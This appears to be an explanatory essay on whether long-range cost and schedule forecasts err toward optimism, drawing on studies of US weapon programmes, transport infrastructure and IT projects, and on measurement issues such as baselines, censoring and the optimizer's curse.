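# Are long-range forecasts of AI capability and cost too optimistic?

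## What counts as an optimistic forecast, and how the error is measured

Governments, companies and researchers forecast years ahead when a technology will work, what it will be able to do, what it will cost and how many units will sell. States commit money to weapons, railways and power stations based on these forecasts. Investors and policymakers now use forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way, from the year machines will match human abilities to the budget of the next data centre. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to ask whether forecasts made years ahead tend to err in one direction, and by how much.

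Here, a forecast is optimistic if the result was less capable, arrived later or cost more than predicted, and pessimistic if the error went the other way. The terms don't depend on whether the outcome would have been good. For example, a 2015 forecast that a dangerous weapon would arrive in 2020 was optimistic if the weapon arrived in 2025.

### Date, capability, cost and quantity

A date forecast is optimistic if the event happens later than predicted or never happens. A capability forecast is optimistic if the system can do less by the stated date than predicted, a cost forecast if the cost is higher than predicted, and a quantity forecast if customers buy fewer units than predicted. A forecaster can make one of these errors without making the others.

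Suppose a plan for an aircraft programme puts development at $10 billion and production at $100 million for each of 100 aircraft. The total is $20 billion, and the unit cost (the total, including development, divided by the number bought) is $200 million. The aircraft then flies on time, meets its specification and costs exactly what the plan said to develop and build, but the buyer takes only 50. The total falls to $15 billion and the unit cost rises to $300 million. The forecasts of quantity and unit cost were therefore optimistic, while the forecast of total cost was pessimistic. Analysts of weapon programmes often restate costs as if the buyer had taken the planned number, a method called quantity normalisation. In this example, it reduces the cost error to zero.

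Quantity also affects cost through the experience curve, the regularity that cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output:

$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-b}$$

Here $x$ is the number of units made so far, $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $C(x)$ is the cost of the latest one. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, a saving of $1 - 2^{-b}$, or about 20% when $b = 0.32$. A forecaster who knows this rate exactly can still be wrong about cost by a wide margin. If she expects three doublings by some year, she will predict that cost falls to 51% of today's level. If cumulative output doubles six times instead, cost falls to 26%, and her forecast was pessimistic by a factor of two because she underestimated output.

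### Bias, spread and the choice of average

Forecast error is usually measured by the overrun ratio, which is the actual cost or duration divided by the forecast, so a ratio of 1.4 means 40% over. Durations are measured from the date of the forecast, so the same delay produces a larger ratio when the forecast horizon (the time from the forecast to the date it names) is shorter. A four-year delay gives a ratio of 2 for a four-year forecast and 1.2 for a twenty-year one.

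Bias is the average error of a set of forecasts, with misses in opposite directions offsetting each other, while spread is how much the individual errors vary. A set can have a wide spread and hardly any bias, and the final budgets of Swedish transport projects are close to this. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) compared the final costs of 276 road and rail projects with the estimates the government used to approve them. The average overrun was 4%, with a standard deviation of 22%.

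Averaging the ratios of actual to forecast cost can make balanced errors look like optimism. If one project costs twice its forecast and another costs half, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25. The natural logarithms of these ratios are +0.69 and −0.69, and their mean is zero, because logarithms treat doubling and halving as errors of equal size. Converting the average logarithm back into a ratio gives the geometric mean.

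The choice of average matters most when a few projects go very wrong. Suppose five projects have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.7. Their mean is 1.40, their median 1.10 and their geometric mean about 1.28. All three can correctly be called the "typical overrun". A treasury that pays for all five needs the mean, weighted by project size, while the median is more useful for judging how one more such project will probably go. Without the project at 2.7, the mean would be under 1.08. Real records are skewed in the same way. In Eliasson's data, the cost of Swedish projects rose by almost 60% on average between their first entry in the national plan and when they were ready to build, but by 20% or less for half of them.

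### What goes into the record

Those Swedish figures also show how much the measured error depends on the baseline, the dated estimate against which the outcome is compared. The planners look badly optimistic if we compare the outcome with the first plan, but nearly unbiased if we compare it with the estimate at the go-ahead. The Suez Canal is an extreme case. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, report that it cost 20 times more than the earliest estimate, but three times more than the estimate from the year before construction began.

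Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue for using the estimate at the decision to build as the baseline, because decision-makers had that number in front of them. Project promoters object that plans change afterwards. The first light-rail line in Los Angeles, for example, gained safer crossings, new fences and better pavements, so it was in a sense no longer the project in the estimate. Flyvbjerg's group replies that promoters routinely leave such items out at the start to keep the total low. The formal decision also may not be the real one. Eliasson points out that Swedish governments rarely drop a project once it is in the plan, and on that view the earlier, much less accurate estimate is the fairer baseline.

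The choice of inflation index can change a measured cost overrun by several percentage points. Between the Swedish plans of 2010 and 2014, construction costs rose by 14% and general prices by 5%. A project whose cost grew by 14% over those years was on budget by the construction index but about 9% over budget in general prices. Both corrections are valid, but a reader comparing two records should check that they use the same one.

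Cancelled projects have no final cost, so most records leave them out. If buyers tend to cancel the projects whose costs are rising fastest, the finished projects make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A median can partly correct for this, because one can rank a cancelled project above all the finished ones without knowing what it would have cost. Adding one such project to the five above raises the median from 1.10 to 1.20, but the mean can no longer be calculated.

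A related problem is censoring, which occurs when the outcomes of some forecasts are not yet known. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a ratio of about 1.6. But these averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the predictions were more optimistic than the ratio suggests. Censoring does not affect the share of students who finished by the day they had predicted, 29.7%, because the unfinished theses can be counted as late.

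With date forecasts, censoring can work the opposite way. Until the event happens, the only errors anyone can record are optimistic. A forecast of human-level AI by 2020 has already failed, while a forecast of 2060 may be decades too late, but nobody can show that yet. Any count of failures before the event will therefore lean towards optimism, whatever the forecasters' actual bias.

### Scoring a probability

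Many forecasts give a probability instead of a single predicted value. The common way to score them is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

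The Brier score measures accuracy but doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. Comparing the average stated probability with the share of events that came true does show this. In another study, Buehler and colleagues asked students how sure they were of finishing a piece of academic work by the time they had predicted. The average answer was 74%, but 37% finished by then. If every student had said exactly 74%, the group's Brier score would have been about 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by all saying 50%.

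One surprising outcome does not establish a bias of this kind. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each. If those chances are right, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the events happens. Four or more would be evidence that her forecasts are poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see that only about once in eighty such sets. Ten forecasts that all depend on the pace of AI research are not independent, so they can fail together, and then they provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

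### Why forecasts might lean

The best-known explanation for optimistic forecasts is psychological. Kahneman and Tversky named the error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (a 1977 report, republished as a paper in 1979). Forecasters rely heavily on the evidence they usually have about the case at hand, though they could also use evidence about how similar cases turned out. They picture the steps of the plan, and each step looks likely to go well. But a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If ten such disturbances each have an independent 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and people don't intuitively add up these risks. Kahneman and Tversky thought that the error often persists even when underestimates are penalized, and that adding a margin for slippage rarely helps enough because people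 stay too close to their first estimate.

Buehler and colleagues tested the idea in five studies. Fewer than half of the thesis students finished by the date they had predicted on the assumption that everything would go as badly as possible. In a later study, students thought aloud while predicting; 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, and 7% were about past experience of any kind. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students given no instructions on how to predict expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Only recalling how earlier assignments had gone changed little. Students who also had to work out what that history implied for this assignment predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

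The correction removed the last group's optimistic bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students left to themselves. Outsiders who forecast when the first group would finish were too pessimistic, with an average of 8.5 days. These results come from students doing tasks that took days or weeks. They show that people can be too optimistic even when very little is at stake, but not how large the effect would be in a ten-year programme.

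Flyvbjerg and colleagues favour a harsher explanation, strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly give low costs or early dates to win approval. In their sample of 258 transport projects, actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates, and 86% of projects cost more than forecast. They argue that honest mistakes would scatter around zero and that honest optimists would learn from them, but they found no improvement over 70 years. They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs in which American transit planners admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not claim final proof that lying is the main cause.

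The argument that forecasters would learn from honest mistakes is weaker than it looks, because a profession could keep making the same one for a long time. Kahneman and Tversky compare errors of judgement to optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. The students in Buehler's experiments attributed their own late finishes to circumstances that might not recur.

The argument from scatter fails because of selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its example, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average.

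Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied this to public works. Let $X$ be a project's true payoff and $Y$ the forecast. Even if forecasts are right on average over all candidates, so that $E(Y - X) = 0$, they proved that

$$E(Y - X \mid \text{selected}) > 0$$

whenever a higher forecast makes selection more likely. A stricter threshold makes the gap wider. They then took 461 candidate projects from the Swedish plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors and let a simulated planner choose the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average overruns of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. That is roughly the size of the overrun in Flyvbjerg's sample, with no liar or optimist anywhere in the model. The noise levels are assumptions, however,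 and the authors say plainly that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument and not his conclusion.

The same arithmetic applies when people quote some predictions and not others. Suppose ten experts name dates for some invention, and their errors are unbiased with a standard deviation of ten years. If newspapers report only the earliest date, the published forecast will be about 15 years too early on average.

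### What evidence would separate the explanations

One possible test is to compare projects under different levels of political pressure. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) holds that honest optimism is the main explanation where such pressure is low, and deliberate understatement where it is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) similarly proposes that bias comes mainly from cognition in small projects and mainly from politics in big strategic ones. But big projects also tend to face stiffer competition for funds and to be harder to estimate, so selection alone would make their forecasts more optimistic. Larger overruns in larger projects therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

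Buehler's students were not chosen for their hopeful predictions and gained nothing obvious by making them. Half of the participants in one study knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. So neither selection nor deceit can fully explain optimistic forecasts. Direct evidence of deceit would be a gap between what forecasters tell their sponsors and what they believe, which takes interviews or internal documents to find. Selection is harder to test directly because rejected proposals are never carried out and so have no outcomes to compare. The nearest substitute is to check whether optimism increases as more proposals compete for the same money.

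Eliasson doubts that anyone can fully separate the causes, and thinks the distinction matters little to a road authority, which should drop projects that turn out too expensive, whatever the cause. It matters more to someone who wants to correct a forecast. Collecting every forecast on a question, not just the famous ones, removes the effect of selective quotation but not a bias that all the forecasters share. Correcting a shared bias requires the outcomes of comparable past projects, as in reference class forecasting, and the correction is reliable only to the extent that those projects resemble the one being forecast.

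## American weapon programmes: forecast costs and quantities against what was bought

The US Department of Defense has reported to Congress on its largest weapon programmes since the 1960s, so the forecast and final costs of many of them can be compared. These forecasts look far ahead. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) examined 156 completed programmes, and the median one took 13 years from the start of full development to the end of production. The cost forecasts were clearly optimistic on average. Forecasts of how many units the military would buy were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, although the most famous cases are cuts.

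### The Selected Acquisition Report

Most of the evidence comes from Selected Acquisition Reports. Under the rules at the time, as Davis, Giles and Tate (2017) describe them in *Complexity in an Unexpected Place*, the Secretary of Defense had to send Congress a report every year on each "major defense acquisition program", the legal category for the largest weapon purchases. Programme managers and their superiors supplied the data. Each report gave past and expected spending, year by year to the end of the programme, along with the schedule, the expected performance and the number of units. A weapon five years away from production therefore already had an official forecast of its production cost.

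A programme must pass three decision points, which the Pentagon calls milestones. After milestone A, engineers develop the critical technologies, usually for one to four years. After milestone B, they turn the design into something a factory can make, and after milestone C, production begins. The estimate officials approve at milestone B is the original baseline for measuring cost growth, even if the programme later receives newer baselines.

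Milestone B is a fairly late baseline. By then, engineers should have shown that prototypes of the main technologies work, and officials have typically spent more than six months reviewing the plan. The record omits any cost increase between the first proposal and that point. As in Eliasson's Swedish data, the errors below are therefore probably smaller than they would be if measured against the first proposals.

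Congress also uses the reports to identify programmes whose costs are rising sharply. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a programme is in "significant" breach when its unit cost rises more than 15% above the current baseline or more than 30% above the original one. The breach becomes "critical" at 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original. A breach leads to a major review, after which the Pentagon generally changes the programme and occasionally ends it. The thresholds apply to unit cost both with and without development costs. Neither figure is adjusted for changes in the number of units, so a programme can breach the limits even if its cost estimate was right.

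### How a smaller order changes the unit cost

Suppose a plan calls for 100 units, with $2 billion for development and $8 billion for production. The military buys 50, and pays $2 billion for development and $4.6 billion for production. The total cost is 34% below the plan, but the cost per unit is 32% above it. If nobody had revised the baseline, that increase would be a critical breach.

To judge the cost estimate, an analyst has to work out what 100 units would have cost. If production follows a 90% experience curve, each doubling of output lowers the average production cost by 10%. The 50 units cost $92 million each to produce, so 100 units would have cost $82.8 million each.

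| | Plan | Outcome | Outcome normalised to 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Development | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Production | $8.0bn | $4.6bn | $8.28bn |
| Total | $10.0bn | $6.6bn | $10.28bn |
| Unit cost | $100m | $132m | $103m |

After normalising for quantity, the programme is only about 3% over its plan. Of the $32 million rise in unit cost, $20 million comes from spreading the development cost over 50 units instead of 100. Roughly another $9 million comes from stopping production early on the experience curve, before unit costs had fallen as far as planned. The remaining $3 million reflects an error in the cost estimate.

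The answer depends on the assumed learning curve, which nobody can check because the last 50 units were never built. The same programme would be 12% over plan with no learning, making the forecast optimistic, but 6% under plan with an 80% curve, making it pessimistic.

In a milder, real case, the Air Force planned to upgrade 31 of its AWACS radar aircraft and then cut the number to 24. The cut raises each aircraft's share of the development cost by 29% and, on a 90% learning curve, raises the average production cost by about 4%. If development had been half of the planned budget, unit cost would have risen by about 17%, enough for a significant breach even if every cost estimate had been right.

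### How large the cost errors were

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found that weapon programmes completed over about 30 years cost on average 46% more than estimated at milestone B, according to a RAND summary reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007). RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* concluded that there was "a systematic bias toward underestimating costs".

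The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, has compiled its own set of programmes from the same reports, with costs in constant dollars and adjusted to the planned quantity. McNicol (2017), in *Post-Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, gives averages for 152 completed programmes that work out at about 35% cost growth overall. RAND's and IDA's estimates differ somewhat, but both are above the 28% that Flyvbjerg's group found for transport projects.

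Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, looked at whether forecasts had improved over three decades. They included programmes that were still running, and the older ones had more time to go over budget, so RAND compared growth in development costs at the same age, five years after milestone B. It found no significant difference between the decades. Neither allowing for the changing mix of aircraft, missiles and satellites nor giving more weight to expensive programmes changed this result.

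IDA's data go back a little further and show one improvement. McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found average cost growth of about 74% for programmes approved in the late 1960s. In 1969 David Packard, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, tightened programme reviews. He also ended a policy of using a single fixed-price contract for both development and production, and required more testing of critical technologies before full development. Average growth halved to about 37%, mainly because far fewer programmes had extreme overruns. Dozens of later reforms had no measurable effect. This is consistent with RAND's result, because RAND's comparison starts in the 1970s, when Packard's rules were already in force.

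A minority of programmes accounts for most of the cost growth. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol and Wu, 2014) uses cost estimates for 151 programmes approved between 1970 and 2007. Programmes whose costs grew by 50% or more averaged 93% growth and accounted for just over three quarters of all the growth in the sample. Another 29 programmes came in below their cost baseline, and the rest averaged 18% growth.

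Air Force cost growth was even more concentrated in a few programmes. Leonard and Wallace (2014), in *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth*, attributed the high average growth among continuing programmes to three space programmes, while the F-35A fighter had by far the largest growth in dollars. These four accounted for 95% of the growth in continuing programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs’ Cost Growth*. Leonard and Wallace also found very little growth in programmes less than ten years old, but this is weak evidence of better forecasting because most of the spending on those programmes was still to come.

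So 46% or 35% is a poor guess for any single programme, which will most likely do better but may do far worse.

The samples also leave out many of the failures. McNicol and Wu's set excludes about 75 programmes that the Pentagon ended with little or no production. McNicol's later averages cover only completed programmes, so they omit four of the five programmes approved in the late 1990s that had very high cost growth, because those four were still unfinished in 2016. For programmes approved between 1987 and 2002, average cost growth was 53% in McNicol and Wu's sample, which included unfinished programmes, and 37% in the later sample of finished ones.

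### Lean years and rich years

IDA's most informative comparison is between programmes approved when defence budgets were tight and those approved when money was plentiful. McNicol's 2022 paper covers two full budget cycles.

| Budget climate at milestone B | First cycle (1965–1986) | Second cycle (1987–2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 46% | 37% |
| Rich | 18% | 2% |

The years are fiscal years, and the figures are average growth in normalised unit cost. The first figure matches RAND's 46% by coincidence. In both climates, the estimators used the same methods and their work went through the same reviews. If weapons were just too novel to forecast, the forecasts should have been about equally bad in both. McNicol concludes that the incentives must have changed.

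His account of those incentives starts with how the Pentagon allocates money. Officials approve programmes one at a time at milestone B, with no overall spending cap. Later, the Army, Navy or Air Force must fit all its plans under a five-year limit. When money is tight, a manager may learn that a programme won't fit under that limit if its cost is estimated realistically. Changing the weapon at that stage is slow and bureaucratic, but changing the assumptions behind the estimate is easy. The manager can assume a lighter aircraft, more reuse of old software, bigger yearly orders or a steeper experience curve. The real cost of the unchanged weapon then emerges a few years later.

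Senior officials could refuse such a baseline, and they have independent estimates to help them. An earlier IDA study looked at 63 programmes and was able to locate the independent estimate, the military's own estimate and the outcome of the review for 25 of them. Cost had been an issue in only eight of the 25. In five of those eight, the official accepted the military's figure over the independent one, and the review changed the programme or its budget in at most three. McNicol doesn't blame this on negligence alone. When budgets are tight, an official has to choose between cancelling programmes, delaying them, making them less capable and approving some of them at prices that probably won't hold, and the last option can look reasonable.

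Larger forecast errors in lean years look like strategic misrepresentation, but selection could produce much the same pattern. When money is short, a programme has to look like a better bargain to be funded, so the funded programmes are more likely to be ones whose costs were underestimated (the optimizer's curse).

The case for deliberate understatement rests on other evidence, which is real but thin. McNicol bases his list of tricks on his experience supervising the Pentagon's reviews of cost estimates. The five decisions against the independent estimate also suggest that officials sometimes set aside a second opinion. Selection and understatement may well operate together, and the IDA data do not show how much each contributes.

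The statistical evidence is also tentative. After allowing for policy changes and programme length, McNicol estimates that approval in a rich year lowered cost growth by 23 percentage points and high priority lowered it by 16. Each estimate has a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The model explains a quarter of the variation between programmes.

The 2% figure is the weakest of the four. The 2017 version of the data had only nine completed programmes in that cell of the table. A programme approved after 2003 counted only if it finished by 2016, and programmes that finish quickly have less time to go over budget. The first cycle, with 35 programmes from rich years, is better evidence.

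Even so, the comparison weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest forecasters would have improved over the decades. Weapon forecasts showed no lasting improvement after the early 1970s either, but their accuracy rose sharply whenever budgets loosened and fell sharply when budgets tightened again. McNicol and Wu ask how the best team could be in place so quickly "when the budgetary sun comes out". The estimators evidently knew how to produce a decent forecast, and whether one went into the baseline depended on how much money was available.

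### Late deliveries

There is less evidence on schedules than on costs, but delays and cost overruns share some causes. An unrealistic development schedule is a fairly common immediate cause of cost growth. A manager can also use one to make a programme look cheaper, because a shorter schedule implies less development work. When development takes longer than planned, the programme is both late and over budget.

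Some delays are deliberate. When budgets are tight, the Pentagon often stretches a programme by buying fewer units each year over a longer period. The forecast date was still optimistic, but the engineers may have done everything on time.

A programme's schedule can also slip while its costs stay under control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Acquisition Report Shows Savings on Space Launch* reports that in fiscal 2021 the largest Air Force and Space Force programmes generally held their costs down compared with the year before, while their projected timelines kept lengthening. The cost estimate for the national security launch programme fell by $1.6 billion, leaving it 29% below its original baseline.

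### Were the quantities too optimistic?

The famous cases suggest that the forecasts were too optimistic. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and got 21. The Navy planned 32 destroyers of the DDG-1000 class and built three. These cuts raised unit costs by spreading the development bill over fewer units. Each B-2's share was more than six times what was planned, and each destroyer's was more than ten times. On a 90% experience curve, the average cost of production would also have been about 30% higher for the bombers and 40% higher for the destroyers, even with perfect cost forecasts.

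People remember the programmes whose quantities were cut sharply, but the median programme approved between 1988 and 2007 bought exactly 100% of its planned quantity, and the mean was 111%, according to McNicol's 2017 paper. Adjusting for changes in quantity lowered measured cost growth for about half of the programmes and raised it for the other half. If the military routinely bought less than it planned, the adjustment would mostly have lowered cost growth.

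Nearly 20% of the programmes that passed milestone B between 1965 and 2009 were cancelled before production, the largest possible shortfall in quantity. If the mean of 111% leaves them out, counting them as zero would lower it to about 89%. That would be a modest optimistic bias, much smaller than the bias in cost, and it would come from cancellations rather than routine cuts.

Cost growth can also lead to quantity cuts, which raise unit cost further. Suppose that production in the 100-unit plan turns out 25% more expensive than forecast at any quantity. Buying all 100 units would cost $12 billion instead of $10 billion, a 20% overrun. If the military keeps to its original budget, the $8 billion for production buys only 77 units, 23 fewer than forecast. Unit cost rises to $130 million, which is 30% above the plan, compared with 20% if all 100 units were bought.

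With a fixed budget the process stops there. It becomes a spiral only if Congress or the Pentagon responds to the higher unit cost by also cutting the budget, which reduces the number of units and raises the unit cost again. The best reason to normalise the cost back to 100 units is that this recovers the original 20% error.

Forecasts for the AMRAAM air-to-air missile were wrong on both cost and quantity. The 1988 plan was for 24,320 missiles, but in 1992 the Pentagon cut the number to 16,427 and doubled the expected cost of each. Together, these changes would have raised the programme's total cost by about 35%. On a 90% learning curve, cutting the order by about a third would raise the average production cost by only about 6%, so the smaller order explains at most a small part of the doubling. Rising costs more likely helped to cause the cut, but the end of the Cold War also reduced demand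 for missiles, so the causes are hard to separate.

The AMRAAM's later history is more encouraging. By 2017 the services planned to buy 17,312 missiles, 71% of the number planned in 1988, with the last order expected in 2025. The purchases would be spread over almost four decades, and the later missiles have satellite navigation and a two-way data link that the first ones lacked. The shortfall from the original forecast is 29% only if all these versions count as the same missile.

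Davis and colleagues found that the units in nearly every programme differed from each other, but the official reports usually counted them as if they were identical. The reports on the Army's Gray Eagle drone show two units for 2015 where the budget shows 19, because the reports count companies of soldiers with several aircraft each and the budget counts aircraft. A programme to protect Navy fighters from missiles lists 12,805 units for one version of its equipment, although the Navy bought fewer than 600 of the aircraft concerned. Most of these units are presumably disposable decoys. The average cost of that version is $90,000 a unit, compared with $2.5 million for the next.

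An experience curve assumes that every unit is the same, so these differences also affect the cost record. The empty weight of an F-16 fighter rose by 25% between 1977 and 1994, but the reports still counted each aircraft as one unit. Some of the cost growth that makes the forecasts look optimistic therefore comes from building a heavier aircraft.

### The five-year spending plan

A second official forecast, the Future Years Defense Program, covers all military spending and can be used to check whether the Pentagon tends to expect too much money. The Pentagon publishes it every year, and it covers the budget year and the four years after it. *Assessing the Reliability of the Future Years Defense Program* (Hunter and Sanders, 2021), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares thousands of budget lines for research and procurement with what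 the government later spent.

The plans were informative, though less so for later years. An earlier version of the work, also called *Assessing the Reliability of the Future Years Defense Program* (Sanders, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2020), tested the 2018 plan's figures for 2019. Those figures helped to predict actual spending even after accounting for past spending and the current request. One might have expected less, since the Pentagon's acting comptroller had said that the Secretary of Defense spent no time on anything beyond 2018.

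Whether the plans were too high or too low depended on politics. The 2013 plan was too high because it assumed that Congress would relax its spending limits, which did not happen. The plans for 2015 to 2018 were too low. Budget lines that included war spending often ended more than 20% above the plan, largely because the plan covered that spending only for its first year.

An older study by Leland Jordan, which Hunter and Sanders cite, found that 70% of the Pentagon's budget projections between 1975 and 1995 were higher than what Congress then granted. On that evidence, the Pentagon expected too much money for a long time, but its later plans show that it did not always do so. Expecting too much money is also a plausible cause of quantity cuts, because it leads the Pentagon to start programmes that the actual budget cannot support.

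Hunter and Sanders measured dollars, however, and a budget line can exceed its plan because the military bought more or because each item cost more. The plan also partly reflects what an administration wants. So the CSIS results show how well the Pentagon predicted its spending, but not whether it overestimated the number of weapons it would buy.

The Congressional Budget Office adjusts these plans for past cost growth. When it replaced the Pentagon's cost estimates in the 2020 plan with estimates based on that growth, projected spending on weapons rose by 3.5% over the plan's five years and by 6.1% for 2026 to 2035. These increases are much smaller than the average overrun of 35% or 46%, presumably because much of the money goes to programmes whose estimates have already grown since milestone B.

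### When the buyer changes the order

Not all cost growth is forecasting error, because a cost estimate at milestone B is for a particular weapon. If the military later adds a better radar, the cost goes up even though the estimator made no mistake. In *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, Bolten, Leonard and colleagues (2008) studied 35 mature programmes and listed government decisions as a major source of growth, separate from errors in estimating and scheduling.

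The best attempt to separate the cost of changed requirements from the cost of mistakes uses a Pentagon database that officials compiled over 20 years from 1989. The database distinguishes decisions to buy more or less capability from what its compilers called mistakes. McNicol's 2018 report applied the database's proportions to 45 programmes from the lean years 1987 to 2002, whose costs grew by 37% on average. About 12 percentage points of that growth came from changes in what the military wanted, at most 4 from poor management and outside events, and the remaining 21 from unrealistic assumptions in the original baseline.

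If that split is right, the objection accounts for about a third of the error, and the forecasts were still optimistic by about 25%. The split is rough because it applies the proportions from one database to the programmes in another, and because the 21 points are what was left after subtracting the other causes.

McNicol's 2017 paper gives a further reason for doubt. Programmes that began in lean years and finished before budgets recovered had fairly low cost growth. Most of the overrun came from those that lasted into a rich period, when unit cost rose by about 5% a year, compared with 1.6% in lean times. Managers may have used the new money to repair programmes that had been underfunded from the start, which would mean the baseline was wrong, or to buy improvements, in which case the baseline could have been sound. The cost data cannot distinguish the two, and McNicol thinks that doing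 so would take a detailed look at what changed in each programme.

The first possibility also means that cost growth can understate the forecasters' optimism. A programme that starts with too little money and never gets more may stay close to its budget by delivering a weaker weapon, so the error shows up as missing capability instead of cost growth.

McNicol partly accepts another defence of low estimates. If the Pentagon orders a Cadillac but budgets for a Chevrolet, it will have to find the rest of the money later, but it might have paid about the same for the Cadillac anyway. An overrun of this kind is mostly a matter of the true price becoming known late. It still does some harm, because the missing money has to come from other programmes, which then face cuts and delays of their own. The original estimate was also wrong as a forecast from the start.

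How much weight to give changed requirements depends on what the forecast is for. A test of cost estimators' skill should exclude them, but a forecast of what a new fighter will have cost the country in 20 years should include them, because upgrades are so common that a forecaster can expect them without knowing what they will be. The official reports often leave out these expected upgrades. The Navy has been buying DDG-51 destroyers since 1985, and their unit cost rose slowly for long periods, probably because the Navy gradually improved the ships. Yet the December 2015 report projected falling costs for the rest of the programme, apparently without allowing for further improvements.

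## Roads, railways and computer projects: the overrun record and the correction built on it

Cost forecasts for ordinary roads and railways are usually better than the Pentagon's, but still clearly optimistic on average. This suggests that novelty, which makes a stealth bomber hard to cost, is not the main reason for overruns. Most of the evidence comes from databases that Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and Copenhagen, has built with colleagues. He has used them to develop a way of correcting new forecasts.

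### Public works

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) examined 2,062 public investments of eight types in 104 countries, with most of the projects in the United States and Europe. Because no agency collects such data, they gathered it project by project from accounts, audits, questionnaires, interviews and earlier studies, and included every project with reliable documents.

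The baseline is the estimate made at the decision to build. Cost means construction cost adjusted for inflation, and benefit usually means use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway. A line that takes ten years to fill its trains therefore looks worse in the database than it turns out to be.

Roads cost 24% more than forecast on average, railways 40% and dams 85%. The benefits of roads and bridges were close to forecast, but railways carried 34% fewer passengers than planned and rapid bus lines 58% fewer. Suppose planners expect a railway to produce $2 of benefits for every $1 it costs. With average errors in both forecasts, it produces $1.32 of benefits for $1.40, so it costs more than it is worth.

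Researchers have both cost and benefit figures for only 327 of the projects. In these, the average cost was 53% above forecast and the average benefit 11% below, according to *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). The economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so that the two errors roughly cancel. This sometimes happens, as with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than forecast but brought 90% more benefit. In 80% of cases, however, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

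In the older sample of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 86% of the 258 transport projects went over budget, so at most 14% can have met their targets for budget, schedule and benefits. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the projects that stayed within budget must have opened late or attracted fewer users than promised. Calculating the exact share would require data on all three outcomes for the same projects.

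In that sample, cost overruns averaged 44.7% for railways and 20.4% for roads. Flyvbjerg's group tentatively attributes the difference to how projects are funded or approved. Most federal highway money in the United States reaches the states by formula, so a state gains little by understating the cost of a road. Railways, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a public vote, which gives their promoters a reason to quote a low price. But selection could produce the same pattern, as it could with the Pentagon's larger overruns when budgets were tight.

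### Computer projects

The record for computer projects looks very different. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached.

For 4,677 of these projects, the data included both the estimate in the final business case and the actual cost. The median overrun ratio was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it, but the mean ratio was 1.8. The worst case was a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

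The typical forecast was about right, but the forecasts as a whole were badly optimistic. A manager who has run a dozen projects may never have seen a disaster, so she may reasonably conclude that her estimates are sound.

The researchers found that ratios above 2 follow a power law. If $X$ is the final cost divided by the forecast, their fitted curve gives

$$P(X > x \mid X > 2) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

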